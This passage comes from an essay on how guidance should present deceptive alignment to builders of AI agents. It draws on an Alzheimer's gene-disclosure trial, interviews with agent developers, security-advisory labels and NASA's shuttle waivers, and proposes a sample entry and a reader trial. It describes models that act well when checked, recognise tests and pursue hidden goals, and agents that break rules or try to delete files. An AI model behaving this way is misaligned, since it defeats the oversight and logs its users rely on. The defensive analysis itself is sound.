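The REVEAL trial avoided both problems by giving people bad news about a disease that nobody knew how to prevent, then following them for a year. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) studied 162 healthy adults in Boston, Cleveland and New York who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. The researchers tested them for ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. At the time, experts advised against giving healthy people this test, partly because they feared its emotional effects.

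During REVEAL, which ran from 2000 to 2003, a genetic counsellor told participants that the APOE test had no medical benefit. Doctors can do more with the result today. Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025) note in *CONNECT 4 APOE* that patients considering new Alzheimer's drugs now commonly take the test, because carriers of the variant have a higher risk of side effects.

The trial compared a general warning with a more personal one. The researchers randomly chose 111 people to learn their result and 51 not to. People who didn't learn their result still saw how much a family history raises the risk, and received lifetime risk estimates between 18% and 29%. For the others, the estimates also took account of the gene and ranged from 13% to 57%.

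Participants answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression and distress about the test after six weeks, six months and a year. On average, people who learned their result scored almost the same as those who didn't. Anxiety was 4.5 and 4.4 respectively on a scale up to 63, and depression was 8.8 and 8.7 on a scale up to 60.

These averages mix good news with bad, since 58 of the 111 people learned that they did not carry the variant. The scores for distress about the test, on a scale up to 75, separate the groups:

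| Time since the result | Carriers | Non-carriers | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9.4 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 8.6 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 12 months | 8.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 |

Carriers were more distressed than non-carriers, but on average by less than the five points the researchers considered meaningful. Their distress did not differ significantly from that of people who hadn't learned their result, although the trial was too small to rule out a five-point difference at six weeks. Carriers were more likely to report that the news had affected them badly overall, but they were as likely as non-carriers to say they would take the test again.

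Other studies suggest that learning the result can do some harm. In one study covered by *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, 8 of 27 carriers said they felt depressed a month after learning their result, compared with none of 49 non-carriers. By ten months the number had fallen to 4. A later review, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, describes studies in which learning the result led people to think less of their own memory and do worse on memory tests. Some of them may have tried less hard because they expected to fail, which would be a mild form of fatalism.

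### What people did with the bad news

The participants in REVEAL did not generally give up. For *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease*, Chao, Roberts and colleagues (2008) asked 147 of them a year later whether they had changed their diet, exercise, medicines or vitamins to prevent Alzheimer's. All of them had heard that no preventive measure was proven, yet 52% of carriers had made at least one such change, compared with 24% of non-carriers and 30% of people who hadn't learned their result. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and other illnesses, the difference between carriers and non-carriers remained significant, but the difference between carriers and those who hadn't learned their result did not.

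Some of this activity was probably useless. The most common change in medicines and vitamins was to start taking vitamin E, which was on a handout of treatments that scientists were still investigating and did not recommend. Changing long-term care insurance made more sense, because it helps pay for care even though it doesn't prevent Alzheimer's. Chao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same trial in which carriers were nearly six times as likely as non-carriers to have changed this insurance.

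Builders might make the same mistake as the people who took vitamin E. A team that learns of a hazard but gets no advice may settle for a fix in name only, such as a product whose seller promises to remove the hazard.

Chao and colleagues relied on self-reports, and some participants may have exaggerated. But people who had become fatalistic would have had little reason to report new precautions.

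### People who would rather not know

REVEAL can't show how everyone would react, because many people dropped out before they could learn anything. Of the 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, 139 were never assigned to a group. The researchers turned away nine of them, seven for low scores on tests of mental ability and two for high depression scores, and the other 130 dropped out by choice.

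Some of the 130 may have been avoiding bad news, while others may just have been busy. Either way, the people who remained had chosen several times to continue. They averaged nearly 17 years of schooling, and over 90% were white. The trial excluded anyone with high scores for anxiety or depression, and participants who began with more of either tended to have more of it afterwards. The trial is therefore least reassuring about the people most likely to take a warning badly.

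Among people who wanted to know their result, 16% of those assigned not to learn it then withdrew, compared with 5% of those assigned to learn it. Some in the first group were unhappy about not being told. Builders who consult a checklist before a launch have also gone looking for information, so they may resemble these participants more than they resemble the people who dropped out.

*Dementia risk communication*, a 2021 guide for clinics, also notes that highly motivated volunteers may not react as the public would. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, a survey of healthy adults, asked people to imagine receiving a result. Many expected to feel worried and sad even if the result showed low risk. Imagined reactions can be worse than real ones, but they may still influence whether someone asks for the information.

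The fear-appeal experiments have a similar weakness. Allen and Witte point out that most of them made people pay attention to the message, so researchers don't know how many viewers at home would change the channel. People reading a checklist can skip an entry even more easily.

Avoidance can also be partial. Allen and Witte describe an experiment by Liberman and Chaiken in which people scrutinized frightening information about their health more than reassuring information. This bias was stronger among people to whom the threat applied. The refund team could likewise look hard for flaws in the research on test awareness while accepting its own clean record at face value. Even if the team isn't afraid, it has a motive to do this because it wants to launch.

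### How developers of AI agents rank hard problems

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building AI agents. Before the interview, the developers rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked each developer to rank them and explain the order. Finally, each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and mapped out its causes, its consequences and the measures against it.

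Lee and colleagues report that developers ranked risks higher when mitigations were poorly understood and lower when solutions were easy. If developers mentally filtered out risks they didn't know how to reduce, they would have done the opposite. One developer was especially concerned about leaks of confidential data because an agent could cause them in unpredictable ways and "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet".

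This evidence is thin. Lee and colleagues quote only that one developer in support of the finding and don't count how many others agreed. Only nine of the 35 considered how hard a risk would be to mitigate. A developer might also rank a risk highly in an interview and never work on it.

The systems the developers built are better evidence that people keep working on problems that have no fix. Thirteen developers complained that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and six acknowledged that their controls only reduced the risk. One said an agent can break its rules, so the constraints "are not really constraints". The teams still constrained their agents, which in Witte's terms is controlling the danger rather than their fear of it. Fifteen developers described setting some of an agent's actions or answers in advance, eight limited its tools, and seven had a person confirm or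 revise what it did.

The one frank exception was a developer whose team had used a disclaimer about possible errors. The developer called the disclaimer "a crappy solution" and added, "It's just giving up." Outsiders can easily miss this kind of giving up because the team could still list the disclaimer as a mitigation.

Cost and responsibility seem to have held the developers back more than fear did. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of reducing risks. Twelve worried that restrictions would make their agent less useful or accurate, ten pointed to competing business priorities, and nine to a lack of time.

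Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One developer promised to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but regarded any remaining failures as "basically the organization's responsibility". Another team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners didn't consider a priority, so the team had to find a way around it.

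Ownership matters a great deal for deceptive alignment because an application builder almost never owns the model. The refund team could believe that the hazard is real and that something can be done about it, and still do nothing because it thinks the job is OpenAI's. Witte's theory doesn't cover this reaction well. The team is neither denying the hazard nor fatalistic about it, and more evidence about the hazard wouldn't change its reaction.

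All 35 developers had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, and they came from a single company with its own AI ethics board. Developers who had never thought about these risks, or had given up on them, were unlikely to be in the sample. As in REVEAL, the researchers mostly heard from people willing to face the problem.

### From patients to professionals

Most of the evidence comes from people reading about their own health. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 202 of the 248 samples dealt with a health topic. University students made up 145 of the samples and the general public 45, while professionals had no separate category. The effects did not clearly differ between the groups the researchers could compare, which is some reason to expect similar results from other adults.

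Patients can't give up their own genes, but a builder such as the refund team can decide not to launch, so it always has at least one response that works. By Witte's reasoning, that should make denial less likely, but the team also has to believe that it can carry out the response. A junior engineer may know that a lower cap would limit the damage but have no authority to set it, which leaves the engineer without a usable remedy even though the company has one.

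Builders are also less likely to be frightened, because a deceptive refund agent mainly threatens the customers and the company's money, whereas a high risk of Alzheimer's threatens the person who hears about it. People who aren't frightened have less need for denial, but they may never consider a response, because in Witte's model people ignore a threat that seems trivial. Indifference may therefore be a bigger problem than despair for guidance aimed at builders.

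Even a warning that works may have a limited effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect size of 0.43 when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, but only 0.21 when they recommended a repeated one. If builders respond the same way, a warning is more likely to persuade the refund team to set a cap once than to read the agent's logs every week.

The finding that a warning without an assurance still does some good seems the safest to apply to builders, because it rests on thousands of people and many topics. REVEAL is harder to apply because its participants discussed their risk with a genetic counsellor, and the researchers checked on anyone whose scores became worrying. A builder reads a checklist alone, often shortly before a deadline. The IBM developers are much closer to the intended readers, but the interviews did not test how anyone reacts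 to a warning.

Researchers could test this directly by giving several hundred application builders the same checklist and the same agent to configure, then adding an entry on deceptive alignment, with no remedy, to half of the checklists. They should compare the caps and approvals each group chose and check whether builders who saw the entry neglected the other items, which would be the clearest sign that the warning had made them give up.

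## How to write an entry for a hazard that has no fix

Research on warnings suggests that an entry works better when it gives readers something to do, and that readers can learn a measure is weak without rejecting the whole warning. Software vendors' security advisories already have standard labels for flaws that nobody has fixed. Editors of AI guidance could borrow most of these labels, although none quite fits deceptive alignment.

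### How security advisories label a missing fix

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards organisation OASIS, is a format for advisories that both people and software can read. Version 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025 (OASIS, 2025), and CISA includes it in advisories on industrial and medical equipment, according to CISA's *Transforming Vulnerability Management*. OASIS has since released a draft of version 2.1 for public comment (OASIS, 2026).

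A vendor lists one or more "remediations" for a flaw and gives each a category. OASIS defined five categories in version 2.0. The February 2026 draft by OASIS adds `fix_planned` and `optional_patch`:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `vendor_fix` | The product's author has issued an official fix, which readers can assume fully resolves the flaw unless the advisory notes otherwise |
| `workaround` | Users can avoid exposure to the flaw by configuring or deploying the product in a certain way |
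| `mitigation` | Users can reduce the risk, but the flaw remains in the product |
| `fix_planned` | A fix is planned but not ready, and the vendor should give an expected date |
| `no_fix_planned` | There is no fix and the vendor does not plan to provide one at any time, often because it has retired the product |
| `none_available` | There is currently no fix or other remediation |
| `optional_patch` | Users don't need the patch, but may want it for another reason, such as to stop a security scanner from raising an alert |

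A vendor that uses `no_fix_planned` or `none_available` should also explain why there is no fix. In one type of CSAF document, OASIS requires vendors to include an "action statement" for every product they know a flaw affects, and it accepts either category as a complete answer. A vendor with nothing to offer can therefore fill in the form truthfully, as MITRE's writers can with their category for limited or ineffective mitigations.

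Under version 2.0, a vendor could use `none_available` to announce that it was developing a fix. The draft also gives that case its own value, `fix_planned`, so customers can tell whether a fix is coming when they decide whether to wait or replace the product.

The draft still has no way to record that prompt injection has several mitigations but no known fix. It doesn't let a vendor combine `none_available` with a mitigation for the same product. `no_fix_planned` would wrongly suggest that developers had stopped looking for a fix, and with `fix_planned` the vendor would be promising a fix that nobody has. That leaves `mitigation`, which indicates that the flaw remains but not whether a fix is coming.

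AI guidance therefore needs another status, "no known fix", for hazards that researchers are still working on, with no solution yet and no expected date for one. Editors should be able to give an entry this status and still list mitigations.

The way software displays a label can also obscure its meaning. DefectDojo, a tool that collects security findings, imports all CSAF remediations into a field called "mitigation", so a reader could find `none_available` listed as a mitigation. It also rates an advisory without a severity score as "Medium", because a lower rating could hide it from users who filter out minor findings. Deceptive alignment has no agreed score either, so an editor who sorts hazards by score would need a similar default.

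### Six fields for an entry

The following format is a proposal. It borrows from CSAF and from the earlier evidence on how guidance fails.

1. **The hazard in one sentence.** The sentence should describe what could happen in the reader's own system. "Misalignment" alone would mean little to many application builders.
2. **The evidence and its date.** Readers should be able to tell whether researchers have observed the hazard or only have reason to expect it. A date lets them judge whether the evidence is still current. CSAF has an optional date for information about threats, for the same reason.
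3. **Fix status.** The editor chooses "fix available", "fix planned", "no known fix" or "no fix planned".
4. **Who could remove it.** Many of the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed felt limited responsibility for components built by other teams. If the entry names the party that could remove the hazard, builders know whom to ask. CSAF can also record whether each party's work on a flaw is open, in progress or completed, and "completed" warns readers not to expect anything more from that party.
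5. **What this reader can do.** The options are to avoid the hazard, limit the damage, watch for signs of it, or accept the remaining risk in writing. Nine of the IBM developers had to rely on their own judgement to identify risks, and one described having "zero resources available".
6. **What would change the entry.** The editor states what evidence would lead to a revision and sets a date for the next review. Otherwise "no known fix" could stay in place for years after someone had found one.

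The fix status comes before the measures so that readers don't mistake the measures for a cure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows why order matters. A piece of foam had hit the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers used a slide to brief colleagues on the possible damage. They mentioned only at the bottom of the slide that the foam might be 640 times larger than the debris used to calibrate their model. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

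The Board also warned that people inevitably lose information when they condense a risk assessment to fit a standard form. That applies to this format too, so each entry should link to the research behind it.

### An entry on deceptive alignment

Suppose a small team is building an agent that writes and edits a company's software, using another company's model. The entry for this team could read:

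> The model behind your coding agent may behave well while people are checking it and pursue a different goal when it has the chance. As of December 2026, researchers have not shown that any released model has such a goal, but they cannot rule it out, and nobody can tell you how likely the hazard is in your model. Models often recognise tests, and outside testers saw signs of this in 41% to 51% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, depending on the setting. The hazard has no known fix. Only the model's developer could remove it, and no developer yet knows how, but you can ask yours how test awareness affected its safety results. You can limit the damage by keeping the agent off code where one hidden flaw could cause harm you can't repair, and by giving it a separate copy of the code with no passwords or customer data. A person should read every change before you use it, and you should accept no more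 changes than your reviewers can read carefully. These limits should stay in place even if the agent has a clean record. Every command should be logged where the agent cannot edit the log, and a named person should compare the log with the agent's own account of its work. Someone with authority to stop the launch should sign for the remaining risk, and the approval should record what the agent can reach and when the approval expires. This entry would change if someone found a method that reliably finds hidden goals or confirmed a case in a released model, and its next review is in March 2027.

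The entry limits the number of changes because a coding agent has no equivalent of the refund agent's $50 cap. If the agent writes 3,000 lines a day and the reviewers can read only 600 carefully, four-fifths of the code will go live without a proper check. "Have a person review the code" would then be a safeguard mostly in name. Even careful reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw, so the entry also advises against using the agent at all on some code.

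The entry's advice is to keep passwords away from the agent, because a team can reverse a bad edit but not a leak. One IBM developer made sure that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but that only works for actions inside the team's own systems. Another said the agent would never use a sales database and Google Search together if the database held confidential data that Google Search wasn't approved to receive. A coding team could apply the same rule to private code and web access.

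These precautions would be useful even if the model had no hidden goals. Security staff at IBM flagged one agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files. A coding agent that made the same mistake in a separate copy could do much less damage.

The entry's main drawback is that it takes up more than 200 words, so 20 entries like it would fill a short booklet. An editor should reserve the full format for severe hazards and give the others a line or two.

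### Two poor versions

A writer who had to fill in a "mitigations" column might produce this instead:

> **Model misalignment.** Choose a trusted model provider. Validate the model's alignment before launch. Instruct the agent to act honestly. Monitor for unusual behaviour. **Status: mitigated.**

Each instruction sounds reasonable, but most would do little against hidden goals, and a team reading them would not learn that the hazard will remain. A manager who read that the hazard was "mitigated" might let the agent publish its own code.

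Another writer might be candid about the gap and offer nothing else:

> **Your model may be deceiving you about its true goals.** No test can prove that it isn't, and nothing can fix this. The consequences could be catastrophic.

This version is more honest, and more people will probably finish it because it is short. But many readers will take "nothing can fix this" to mean that nothing can be done. The warning also leaves out how weak the direct evidence is, so a sceptical engineer who knows the research could dismiss it as exaggeration. A team that believed it would still have to work out its own precautions.

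### Where to put the entry

An editor can put the entry in the main list of hazards, in a separate register of unfixed hazards, or in a statement of residual risk that someone must approve before deployment.

| Placement | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | Builders see the hazard while they are still designing the system | It takes attention from other entries, and a "mitigations" column encourages nominal ones |
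| Separate register | The main list stays short and the register has room for detail | Readers may skip it, entries go out of date, and authors can use "no fix" as an excuse to stop work |
| Statement before deployment | The person deciding whether to launch sees what remains | It comes after the team has spent its money, and approval can become a routine signature |

NASA's space shuttle program is a warning about separate registers. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on its Critical Items List, and 4,222 of them were in the most serious class, for failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. When engineers couldn't redesign or replace a part, NASA granted a waiver so that the shuttle could fly. By 2003, it had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222, or about 77%.

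The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Only the most expert users could work effectively with the part of the database that held them. Reviewers had warned in 1988 that the written reasons for keeping critical items seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

NASA had documented the hazard that destroyed Columbia. The shuttle's heat protection was on the list, and a separate hazard report covered debris strikes. After foam came off during an earlier flight, officials called the problem an "accepted risk" and let the next shuttle launch. The rationale relied partly on 112 flights without dangerous foam damage. During Columbia's last flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, wrote that this rationale "was lousy then and still is".

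The Board also blamed schedule pressure and a poor safety culture, so NASA might have made the same decision with a better register. But the case shows that people can write down a hazard, formally accept it and then stop thinking about it. It also shows the danger of relying on a clean record, which is why the entry on deceptive alignment warns against it.

NASA later cut the number of waivers. In *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, Wayne Hale, then deputy manager of the shuttle programme, said that removing the clutter had made the system much more useful and would keep managers focused on the real problems. Hale was judging his own programme, but his view fits the evidence that long lists use up readers' attention.

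"No fix" can also be an excuse in any of the three places. A model developer might use the label for a problem it could solve but doesn't want to pay for. Editors should therefore require a reason for the label and have someone outside the developer check it. If a fix exists but the developer won't fund it, the accurate status is "no fix planned", which lets customers complain or choose another supplier.

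Combining two of the placements may work best. The editors would put the few most severe hazards in the main list, where builders will see them while they can still change their designs. The team would copy the "accept in writing" line into its launch approval, so that someone with authority has to read it. The editors could keep the remaining hazards in a register for their own reviews, but builders shouldn't have to find it.

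### What is in use, what researchers have tested and what is new

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| CSAF 2.0 categories | In use |
| `fix_planned` and `optional_patch` | In the draft of CSAF 2.1 |
| A register of accepted hazards | Used by NASA, with poor results |
| Statements of residual risk | Required in machinery safety |
| Reports that pair AI risks with mitigations | Tested on developers |
| "No known fix", the six fields, the sample entry and the combined placement | Proposals that nobody has tested |

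The test on developers comes from *RiskRAG* (2025), which describes a system that writes risk reports on AI models. The system draws on real incidents and the documentation of similar models, and matches mitigations to the risks. In the main experiment, 38 AI developers chose between two models for a job, then read more about the models and could change their choice. Each developer did this twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the models' ordinary documentation.

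Three evaluators scored the developers' written reasons. After reading RiskRAG reports, developers identified significantly more risks and mitigations and explained the trade-offs better. Their confidence in their choices also fell further, which the researchers linked to more cautious reasoning. With RiskRAG, 82% changed their choice, compared with 76% without it, a difference of only about two people among 38.

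The experiment suggests that a better-organised report can improve how developers think about risk. It doesn't show how they would react to a hazard with no fix, because the reports weren't designed to test that.

### A reader trial

To compare the versions, researchers could assign application builders at random to five groups, whose checklists would differ only in how they treated deceptive alignment:

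| Group | What the checklist contains |
|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing on deceptive alignment |
| Precautions only | The full entry's precautions, with ordinary mistakes and prompt injection as the reasons |
| Nominal entry | The version marked "mitigated" |
| Alarm only | The warning without advice |
| Full entry | The six fields |

Without the precautions-only group, researchers couldn't tell whether builders had responded to the hazard or just followed the extra advice. The group also tests the argument that a checklist can recommend a spending cap because of prompt injection and leave out deceptive alignment.

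Each builder should see only one version. The RiskRAG study could show every developer both kinds of report, but a builder who has read about deceptive alignment will still remember it during the next task.

The builders would set up a coding agent for an imaginary company, choosing what it could access, who would review its work and whether to launch it. Later, they would learn that the agent had made 2,000 changes with no known fault, and that a manager wanted it to publish code without review. The main measure would be the share of builders who still required review.

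The researchers should also measure whether the entry causes harm. They could plant five unrelated faults in the setup, such as a password stored in a log, and count how many each builder fixed. They could ask the builders how likely they thought the hazard was and whether their own choices could limit it, which would help separate denial from fatalism. They could also offer a harmless prototype with no real data, to see whether the full entry made builders refuse even that.

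A guidance publisher could test where to put the entry by showing visitors to its website different layouts and recording how many open the entry. A laboratory trial can't settle this, because participants read what researchers give them. To find out whether those who opened the entry also took precautions, the publisher would need to follow up with some of the teams.

With about 170 builders in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who kept the review. The researchers should decide before the trial which results would count against disclosure. The clearest evidence against it would be builders with the full entry fixing fewer of the planted faults than the precautions-only group, or being less likely to keep the review. Editors would then have good reason to leave the hazard out of checklists, at least in the form tested.

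If the two groups kept the review equally often, disclosure would seem to add nothing to the precautions. Supporters of listing only what readers can act on would then have a strong case, although people who think builders have a right to know could still disagree. But with 170 builders in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so disclosure could have a useful effect even if the groups tied. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 770 builders per group.
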